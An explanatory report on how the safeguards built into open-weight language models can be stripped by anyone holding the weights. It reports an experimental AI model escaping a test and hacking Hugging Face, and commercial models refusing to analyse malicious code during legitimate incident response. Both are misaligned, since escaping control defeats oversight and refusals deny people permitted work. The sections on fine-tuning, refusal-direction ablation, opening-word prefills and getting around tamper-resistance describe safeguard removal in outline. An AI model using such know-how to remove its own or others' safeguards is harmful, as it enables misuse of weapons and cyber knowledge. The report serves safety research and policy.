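# Whether safety constraints can be removed from an AI model by someone who holds its weights

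## What a built-in safety constraint is, and what access to the weights allows

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests. For example, a model will normally refuse to help someone build a bomb. Some developers also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that it has no useful answer to give. Both constraints are built into the model itself, and "safeguard" here means a constraint of this kind.

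A trained model is a set of computer files. Some developers publish the files, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it. Others keep the files private and sell access to the model over the internet. A safeguard that works well against customers of such a service may fail against someone who has the files.

The release of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gave the problem some urgency in 2026. In August Z.ai announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the files for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the files were public. In September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic,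 which competes with Z.ai, tested the released model. They reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Downloadable models are also not far behind the best closed models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put the gap on cyberattack tasks at four to seven months. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

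### From pretraining to refusal

A language model computes its output from its weights, often many billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the calculation affects the next. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has it predict each token from the ones before. After each batch of predictions, a program works out which small changes to the weights would have made the right tokens more probable, and applies them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

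A pretrained model does little more than continue text. If someone types a request for bomb-making instructions, it continues with whatever its training text makes probable. That might be a forum argument, a news story, or real instructions if the training text contained any.

Developers change this behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. As before, training makes small changes to the weights so that the wanted output becomes more probable. Many of the examples teach the model to answer questions, while others pair a dangerous request with a refusal. After enough of these refusals, the model responds to the bomb request with something like "I can't help with that", and it also refuses many dangerous requests that were not in the examples. This is called refusal training, and *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues,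 2024) described it as the primary technical safeguard against malicious use.

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. A model trained to refuse questions about bombs, for example, still has the relevant chemistry in its weights. Anyone else who has the weights can use the same fine-tuning procedure as the developer, but with examples that train the model to comply.

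### Where a constraint can sit

A company that wants to block the bomb request can do so in software around the model. A filter can check the request before it reaches the model, another can check the answer before it reaches the user, and a monitor can watch a long task for signs of misuse. The company can also train the model to refuse such requests (refusal training). Or it can try to make sure the model does not know how to build a bomb, either by leaving the relevant material out of the training data (data filtering) or by training the finished model further to remove the capability (unlearning).

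Developers combine different kinds of safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai built systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor the model's work, and also trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring are software around the model, so only the training changed the weights.

Filters are separate programs from the model, so someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own server without installing them. Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* agrees, but still recommends releasing filters alongside a model, since they help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give other companies something to build into their products.

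Running a model this way is routine. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did it to test GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, without using Z.ai's service. CAISI could not do this with models from OpenAI and Anthropic and had to query them through a service. The versions available to the public that way have what CAISI calls "system-level" safeguards, such as classifiers for dangerous subjects, switched on.

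Someone who holds the weights still has to deal with the model's refusals and its lack of dangerous knowledge, if the developer has managed to achieve that. CAISI calls safeguards in the weights "model-level". It left those of GLM-5.2 in place and tried to get around them only by wording prompts cleverly. It therefore described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well the model resists clever prompts.

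### Access through a service and full access

A customer of a service sends text and gets text back. The company runs the model, so it can limit the number of requests, keep a log, ask customers who they are, close accounts and quickly change its safeguards. In a report on misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had disrupted the activity in each case, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. A failed attack on a service may therefore make the service harder to attack and leave evidence of the attempt.

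Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that this exposure used to hold attackers back. Using a leading model meant "hiding in a panopticon", because their targets and methods might come out afterwards. Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 freed attackers from that risk by letting them run a capable model in private. The deterrent was never complete, since the cases in Anthropic's own report show that some attackers used Claude anyway. But running a model privately does leave attackers less exposed, however good the safeguards in the weights are.

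Full access means being able to read and change a model's weights and its internal activity, with no one monitoring or limiting the attempts. Attackers can try as many times as their time and computing power allow. A failed attempt does no lasting damage, because they can keep an untouched copy of the weights and start again from that. Once one skilled person has removed a safeguard and published the altered weights, others can download an exact copy, so most users of the altered model don't need the skill to remove the safeguard themselves. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

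A service that lets customers fine-tune a closed model with their own examples falls between the two. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have weakened safeguards through such services too. But the company still holds the weights, and it can inspect the examples a customer submits or withdraw the customized model.

The two kinds of access differ most in whether a developer can withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI has no comparable way to withdraw it. Governments face the same limit. In June 2026 US officials forced Anthropic to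 withdraw its most capable models, the episode discussed in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The order could work only because Anthropic held the weights. Once weights are published, existing copies keep working, but the developer can halt further downloads, which the UK AI Security Institute expects to slow the spread, or offer a safer replacement and hope that people switch.

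The developer cannot repair a safeguard once the weights are published, so it has to withstand both the removal methods known at release and those invented afterward.

### Who has full access

Anyone with suitable hardware can have full access to an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download. Hardware does limit who can run the largest models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on high-end data-centre chips, which few people own, but it used cloud servers, which others can also rent. For a closed model, the people with full access are the developer's staff who can reach the weights and anyone who manages to steal them. A thief with a copy can do whatever is technically possible for someone who downloaded an open model. The durability of safeguards therefore also matters to companies that never release their weights, although insiders and thieves differ from the general public in skill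 and motive.

Not everyone who alters an open-weight model is an attacker. Casper and colleagues credit open weights with more widespread research and less concentrated power. Anthropic stressed the risks of open weights in a July 2026 statement, but also called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Refusals can also get in the way of legitimate work. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models to analyse the attack. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that those models refused to look at some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions, and that Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate.

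### Why a tampered model has to stay useful

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity so that a safeguard weakens, whether on purpose or by accident. Overwriting the weights with random numbers would stop the model from refusing, but it would also leave the model unable to answer questions. An attack matters only if the altered model still gives good answers, and counting refusals alone doesn't measure that.

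A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that researchers had often failed to notice when the answers were useless. One published jailbreak translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and its inventors reported that it worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent, and the supposed bomb instructions contained nothing that anyone could act on.

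Their remedy is the StrongREJECT score, a rating from 0 to 1 of how far an answer actually helps with a harmful request. A second language model reads the request and the answer, and judges whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and any refusal scores 0. The other two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is, are given on a five-point scale and converted to run from 0 to 1. If the model doesn't refuse, the score is the average of these two. An answer rated 4 out of 5 for being specific and 3 out of 5 for being convincing has converted ratings of 0.75 and 0.5, so it scores 0.625. A nonsensical answer that doesn't refuse gets the lowest rating on both scales, so it also scores 0. The score differed from the ratings of five human judges by about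 0.08 on average, compared with 0.58 for a method that only searches answers for the wording of a refusal.

Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, so an attacker who relies on wording alone often gets worse answers. Similarly, CAISI found that jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's responses. Changing the weights does not necessarily make answers worse. The StrongREJECT tests included Dolphin, a version of an open-weight model that Dolphin's maker had trained to remove the safety fine-tuning, and it often gave high-quality harmful answers.

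WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy test by Li and colleagues, measures what a model knows, whereas StrongREJECT measures how much it helps with a request. WMDP-Bio consists of four-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons. Li and colleagues removed the most sensitive material so that researchers can publish and share the test. The first version had 1,520 biology questions, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses a set of about 1,270. Blind guessing gives 25%. Li and colleagues measured 65.5% for Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, and 81.6% for GPT-4. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help, since a model can know the separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan. Researchers usually also report a test of general knowledge,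 to check that the rest of the model is intact.

### Two questions about removal

The first question is whether a person with full access can remove a given safeguard and keep a useful model. The second is how much computing power, data, skill and time the removal takes, and how much it would have to take before the safeguard is worth taking into account.

Casper and colleagues write that people can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that practical defences "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous". The experiments they cite show safeguards failing in particular models, which is strong evidence about the models that exist and weaker evidence about every model that anyone could build. If they are right, the value of a defence depends on how much work it adds for someone trying to remove the safeguards, and "sufficiently"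 leaves open how much is enough, and for whom.

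## Preventing accidents and resisting insiders

How hard a safeguard must be to weaken depends on who might weaken it, and some of those people might do it by accident. Suppose four people hold the same model file, and the developer trained the model to refuse requests for help with fraud and weapons.

A hobbyist who wants the model to answer gardening questions in a friendly tone fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples. They have no interest in the model's refusals and don't test them afterwards. In this case, a safeguard works if it survives ordinary training that isn't meant to remove it.

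A casual user who finds the refusals annoying will spend an evening following instructions from the internet and give up if that doesn't work. A safeguard that withstands the well-known methods is enough to stop this user, at least until someone more skilled publishes an altered copy of the model for others to download.

A criminal group that wants the model to write convincing fraud messages can hire a specialist, rent computers for weeks, and start again from an untouched copy of the model after each failure. It can also read how the developer built the safeguard and choose an attack to suit, which researchers call an adaptive attack. If the safeguard withstands only the usual methods, it delays the group only until it finds an unusual one that works.

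An engineer at the company that developed the model may have helped build the safeguard. The engineer has access to the original training examples and the company's software and computers, and may have permission to change how the model refuses. If the company has kept a copy of the model from before refusal training, the engineer could use that copy instead of removing the safeguard.

The casual user and the hobbyist differ in intent. The criminal group has more skill, money and patience than the casual user, and the engineer has permission. A safeguard can stop one of these people and be useless against another, so a developer who calls a model tamper-resistant has to specify whose tampering it resists.

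### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave the first evidence that someone like the hobbyist can weaken refusals by accident. They used Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI allowed customers to fine-tune. They trained each model on popular collections of everyday instructions and answers, going through each collection once, and used the officially recommended settings for Llama.

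Before and after the training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that got a 5.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% after training on another. For the Llama model, the same collections raised the rate from 0.3% to 16.1% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively. Training the Llama model to answer questions about images raised the rate from zero to 18.8%. The starting figures differ because each collection came with its own standing instructions.

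Harmless training weakened the refusals without removing them, since most answers still fell short of the top rating for harmfulness. By contrast, when Qi and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, 88.8% of its answers received the top rating. But even a partial loss can matter in a product. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that adapts a model as a tutor for high-school students, trusts the original safeguards and never checks whether they survived.

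Careless training makes the damage worse. Larger changes to the weights at each step, and fewer examples per step, generally led to more harmful answers. More passes through the examples did not always increase harmful answers, and Qi and colleagues suspect this is because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. Refusals weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other topics.

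An obvious remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the dataset that had produced the 31.8% rate. The rate fell to 21.8% with 250 added examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000, but stayed well above the original 5.5%.

Screening the training data doesn't solve the problem either. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filters can catch openly harmful examples but usually miss harmless examples that weaken safety, because these have no harmful content to detect.

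Later work confirms the effect and shows that it depends on the examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers selected ordinary examples whose representations inside the model resembled those of harmful ones, and found that training on them weakened safety. Its own experiments train a model on harmless answers to harmless requests it had wrongly refused, then test when the new willingness to answer spreads to harmful requests. This makes accidents and attacks harder to tell apart, since an attacker could deliberately choose the innocent-looking examples that do the most damage, a risk Qi and colleagues warned of in 2023.

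The weakening may be reversible. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a refusal mechanism near the model's output, and that this explains why refusals are fragile but can recover.

Adapting a model for a harmless purpose doesn't always make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical model broke safety rules less often in seven of the pairs. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.451). Models from the UltraMedical family did consistently better than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did worse. Among the MedGemma models, the small one did worse and the large one better. These are finished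 models from different makers, so the comparison is weaker evidence about cause than the before-and-after tests of Qi and colleagues. It does show that a hobbyist can't predict the effect on safety from the subject of the training.

A single test after fine-tuning may not show whether a model is still safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by the National Research Council Canada for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends repeating the fine-tuning, answer generation and scoring several times before drawing a conclusion about safety. Few hobbyists will do that, so a safeguard that survived ordinary fine-tuning would be useful even if any determined attacker could defeat it.

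### The safety regime and the security regime

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a "safety regime" and a "security regime". In the safety regime there is no adversary, and the aim is to prevent accidental misuse and make safeguards harder to remove by mistake. The security regime involves motivated attackers whose skill and budget may vary.

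Rosati and colleagues designed a defence that works in the safety regime but fails in the security regime. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps. If the model's errors change very sharply as the weights change, the steps have to be tiny, because larger ones wreck the model. The defence multiplies some of the weights to make the errors change extremely sharply, and adds layers of calculation that cancel the multiplication's effect on the model's answers. The model behaves almost exactly as before until someone tries to train it, when steps of normal size wreck it and steps small enough to be safe have no effect.

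The test used an 8-billion-weight Llama model that had undergone unlearning aimed at its biology knowledge. Without the defence, ordinary fine-tuning brought the model's score on WMDP-Bio, a test of weapons-related biology knowledge, back above 60% within about 20 to 120 steps. With a strong enough version of the defence, the model broke down in every run, at every step size tested.

This defence would stop the hobbyist from weakening the refusals by accident, but it would also stop them from teaching the model about gardening, because it blocks all further training. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later versions might block only some kinds of training. The casual user would probably also give up, since the usual instructions would produce a broken model.

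The criminal group could hire someone who understands the defence. Rosati and colleagues show that such a person can add more layers to the model, spread the multiplication across them and then train normally. On a small model with the strongest version of the defence they tried, this raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases would inconvenience an attacker but hardly stop one, though they would be larger for a larger model.

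Rosati and colleagues conclude that even a defence that forces attackers to do a substantial amount of training deters only those with little skill and few resources. They think it would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons. The security regime therefore covers attackers ranging from casual users to governments, and a developer needs a finer scale to decide which of them a safeguard is meant to stop.

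### Two scales of attackers

Such a scale already exists for industrial control systems, the computers and devices that run machinery in places like factories and power plants. IEC 62443, a series of international security standards for these systems, grades protection by the means, resources, skills and motivation of the person it has to withstand. According to PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, level 1 covers "casual or coincidental violation", and levels 2 to 4 cover deliberate violations by increasingly capable attackers. Level 0 is for systems with no particular security requirements.

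Manufacturers describe each level by the kind of person it guards against. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* assigns level 1 to mistakes by individuals with no attack skills, level 2 to an isolated hacker, level 3 to a group of hacktivists or terrorists, and level 4 to a nation state with teams of specialists. The guide for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, assigns level 3 instead to experts working for profit, including companies, and level 4 to government organisations that pursue their targets regardless of cost.

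Protection against accidents is level 1, the lowest on this scale. The ISA Security Compliance Institute, which represents plant owners, suppliers and certification bodies, recommends level 2 as the minimum in *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024), because level 1 covers only casual or coincidental access and misuse.

The standard's publisher, IEC (2013), describes how a project divides a plant into zones and sets a target level for each according to its risk. Designers then compare the system's actual level with the target. A weak component is acceptable if other measures make up for it and the designers document them. The same reasoning suits a closed model, because the company can make up for weak refusals with filters, monitoring and locked accounts. A downloaded model lacks these measures, so the safeguard in its weights has to reach the target by itself.

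*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, sets out a security scale specifically for model weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. They defined five categories of attackers, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers up to OC3.

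| Level | IEC 62443, for industrial control systems | RAND, for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accidents and casual misuse | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and little motivation | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders |
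| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extended resources, specialist skills and high motivation | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | No such level | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

The levels on the two scales don't match. IEC's level 1 includes honest mistakes, whereas RAND's level 1 covers only deliberate attacks, so the hobbyist fits on the IEC scale but not on RAND's. The casual user would be at about level 2 on the IEC scale and level 1 on RAND's, and the criminal group would be at level 3 on both.

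RAND's levels describe how hard it is to steal a model's weights, not how well the model resists tampering. Its researchers assume that a thief can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. They exclude open-weight models because guarding one copy of a file is pointless when anyone can download it. Still, their categories help describe who might try to remove a safeguard from a stolen or downloaded model.

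The engineer is harder to place because the four things that the IEC levels take into account don't include permission, and an employee with modest skills may be able to do what a skilled outsider can't. RAND puts insiders in the same category as criminal syndicates because protecting against either requires a similar investment, though its researchers note that the measures overlap only partly. A state may also bribe, blackmail or plant an employee, who then has the state's expertise and money as well.

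### Why a safeguard in the weights does not bind the developer's staff

A developer has to be able to change its own models. If a model refuses too many harmless medical questions, for instance, engineers retrain it to answer them. The same software can train the model to answer harmful questions, and it cannot detect whether the person running it is correcting a fault or removing a safeguard.

A developer could try to make the finished model resist further training, but this would also make the model harder to repair. The developer could keep a secret method of bypassing the resistance, or an unprotected copy for future work, but the protection would not stop staff who had access to either one.

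Employees also know how the safeguard works. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five levels from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. It notes that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can be enough to pass on an important idea. It recommends dividing knowledge so that few people know a whole method, with formal controls on insider risk from level 3. If a defence depends on the attacker not knowing its design, as the one by Rosati and colleagues largely does, a departing engineer can defeat it without taking any files, by describing the design to someone who already has the weights.

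The developer therefore has to control what its staff can do with the weights. An employee might copy the weights and take them elsewhere, or might train a less restricted version on the company's own computers and use it there. The controls that RAND recommends are mainly for preventing theft, and some help more than others against unauthorised retraining.

### Controls around the weights

RAND's researchers called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2, but they did not require that level to stop them. Protection against insiders begins at level 3, and much of it consists of reducing the number of people with authorised access. The experts disagreed strongly about how far to reduce it. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls drastically, for example to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

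RAND suggests easing this conflict by letting staff work with the weights only through restricted software. Researchers rarely need to read all the weights freely, so the software can run the operations they need without giving them a file to copy. This would make it harder for the engineer to steal the model. But if the software accepts any training examples, the engineer could still use it to train the refusals away. To prevent that, someone has to check what a training run is for as well as who started it.

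Requiring approval from two people provides such a check. RAND lists this "multiparty authorization" among its level 3 rules for sensitive work with the weights. A dishonest engineer then has to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. How much this helps depends on whether the colleague understands the request and has time to examine it. An altered set of training examples can be hard to recognise, especially since harmless examples can also weaken refusals.

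Logging leaves evidence of what each person did. RAND expects a log of access to the weights even at level 1. At level 2 the system records all sensitive actions in a log that staff can add to but not edit, and at level 3 people and automatic tools watch for unusual activity. A log doesn't stop anyone, but it may deter an engineer who fears losing their job or going to prison. It does less against someone who plans to disappear after copying the weights, because an investigation can't bring back a file that has spread. By 2024 the weights of at least one leading model had leaked permanently, and RAND's researchers thought a second leak arguably counted too.

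The weights of leading models take up terabytes, so copying them through a slow connection takes a long time, which gives the developer some time to notice. At level 4, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the storage system. The experts had a heated debate about these limits too. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

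A developer can also tie the weights to particular machines. With confidential computing, a processor keeps data in a protected area while working on it, and the system gives the decryption key only to approved software on approved hardware. An employee who copies the encrypted file can't read it on a computer at home. RAND places confidential computing at level 4. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, but in mid-2024 they did not think it was ready for everyday use with large models.

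Tying weights to hardware restricts where someone can use them, but does not by itself restrict how an authorised engineer changes them. If the approved software includes a training program, the engineer can run it on an approved machine. If the engineer also decides which software to approve, the protection is weaker still. The hardware gives little protection against the developer's own staff unless different people approve the software and run it.

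At level 5, RAND calls for supervising everyone with access to the place where the weights are stored, and for rules that prevent even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Its researchers wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach this level, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic put its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard is part of a policy that requires stricter precautions as the company's models become more capable. The measures Anthropic announced included requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. It designed them mainly to stop attackers without the resources of a state, such as criminal groups. That month it also revised the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders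 from the threats ASL-3 must protect against. It defined these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request more access. An engineer whose job is to retrain the model would normally fit that definition.

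## How refusals are removed, and why it is easy

Someone who holds a model's weights has removed its refusals when the altered model answers harmful requests in general and remains about as capable as before. Researchers check whether it complies by giving it harmful requests that played no part in the alteration and counting how many it answers. They check its capability with ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning.

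A trick that works on a single request doesn't meet this definition. Some attackers use a program to search for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes a model answer one particular request when added to the end of it. They run a new search for each request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, call such attacks "prompt-specific". Once refusals are removed, anyone can ask the altered model about bombs or malware in plain words and get an answer.

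### A small change on top of intact knowledge

The main explanation for why removal is easy is that refusal training changes so little. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of this explanation in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They asked what fine-tuning does to an ability a model already has. It might delete the ability, strengthen a different one that the model uses instead, or leave the ability in place and add a small adjustment on top, which they called a "wrapper".

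Nobody knows exactly which abilities a chatbot has, so Jain and colleagues worked mostly with small artificial models whose abilities they had chosen. One model counted how often a certain letter appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count a second letter, using strings in which the second letter always outnumbered the first by the same amount. The model could get the right answer by counting the first letter as before and adding a constant, which would be the wrapper.

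In experiments by Jain and colleagues, fine-tuning usually only added a wrapper around the model's existing abilities. Deleting a few weights or neurons could return a model to its old task, and a few steps of further training also revived the old ability. They saw the same revival in language models trained on short, simple stories.

On this account, a chatbot's knowledge of explosives is the old ability and its refusal to discuss them is the wrapper. The experiments involved counting letters, which is very different from refusing to explain a bomb, so they suggested this explanation for chatbots but did not establish it. Arditi and colleagues cite a closer case, in which Lee and others fine-tuned a language model to be less toxic and then undid the change by rescaling a small number of weights.

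### The first words of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two small chat models 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Google Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

They then took the pretrained versions of these models, which had no refusal training, and supplied the opening words of their answers. Without a supplied opening, the pretrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining text contains many refusals, and text that begins as a refusal normally continues as one. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin.

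Refusal training seems to change mostly the first few tokens of a model's answer. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that chat models and pretrained models gave to each token in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed sharply for the first few tokens and much less after that, so a chat model that gets past the opening continues much as the pretrained model would. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

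Qi and colleagues trace this to the way developers train refusals. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. Developers also train a model by rewarding or penalising its own answers. But a model that already opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so this training has little effect on how it would continue one.

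The same weakness helps explain why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly, since the fine-tuning affects the opening tokens most. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Training can make refusals less shallow than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as a standard method, and still 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of the answer. The resulting models better resisted attacks that supply the answer's opening words. However, someone with the weights can also interfere with the calculation that leads to a refusal.

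### One direction in the model's activity

As a model processes each token, every layer (stage of the calculation) updates a long list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are the model's internal activity. A "direction" is a fixed pattern across the list, with some numbers going up and others down in set proportions. The activity can contain any amount of this pattern, whatever else it contains, just as a ship can travel any distance north, however far east it goes.

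Arditi and colleagues ran 13 open-weight chat models, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights, on harmful and harmless requests. For each model, they compared the average activity on the two kinds of request and looked for a direction that separated them. In every model they found one that controlled refusal. The model answered most of the harmful requests when they erased this direction from its activity, and refused harmless ones when they added it. For example, with the direction added, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

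An attacker can make the erasure permanent by editing the weights so that no layer can write this pattern into the activity. The edit needs no training and no examples of harmful answers. For a model with 70 billion weights, it cost less than $5 in computing.

Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on 159 harmful requests. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models answered 79% and 84% of them, about as many as with the best prompt-specific attack. The smallest Llama 2 model answered 79.9% without its default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that contained safety guidelines, and 22.6% with it. The higher figure is the relevant one for people who run the model themselves, because they can leave out the system prompt.

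The edit did little damage to the models' abilities. After the edit, the largest Llama 3 model scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics, down from 91.2%. Scores did fall consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The largest model of each family lost 1 to 3.5 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers subjects such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss.

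This finding fits the evidence about opening words, because Arditi and colleagues looked for the direction in the model's activity between the end of the request and the first words of the answer. They also found that a gibberish string that worked as a jailbreak strongly suppressed the same direction. This suggests that the string and the edit defeat the same mechanism, although the researchers tested only one string on one small model.

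Arditi and colleagues described their work as an existence proof and warned that the result might not hold for larger or future models. They also did not know what the direction represents, and it could be something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

### Evidence that refusal is more than one direction

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, questions too vague to answer, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction. The similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

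Erasing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals of unsafe requests, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague, incomplete or beyond their abilities. These remaining refusals hardly hinder an attacker, who loses little if the model asks for a missing detail. Joad and colleagues could also broadly suppress all 11 kinds of refusal by erasing a single direction calculated from a mixture of them. Adding any one of the 11 directions instead made every kind of refusal more common, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused.

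*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two further objections. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse, so it may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that this signal becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. A company could use the signal to stop an answer partway through, but people who run their own copy of the model don't have to install such a safeguard.

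The single direction is therefore a simplification, but refusals are still easy to remove. An attacker can erase a mixture of directions, as Joad and colleagues did, or use fine-tuning, which doesn't require finding a direction.

### Removal with and without training

An attacker who fine-tunes a model to comply doesn't need to understand how it refuses, because the training procedure determines which weights to change. The attacker does need suitable examples and enough computing power to train the model. Fine-tuning can also add knowledge the model lacked.

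Methods that don't involve training either change the model's activity while it runs or edit the weights once. They take fewer resources than training and don't require anyone to collect harmful answers, but they can only bring out knowledge the model already has. Supplying the opening words of an answer takes even fewer resources. It gets around the refusals without removing them, since the weights stay unchanged, but the same opening can be used for every request.

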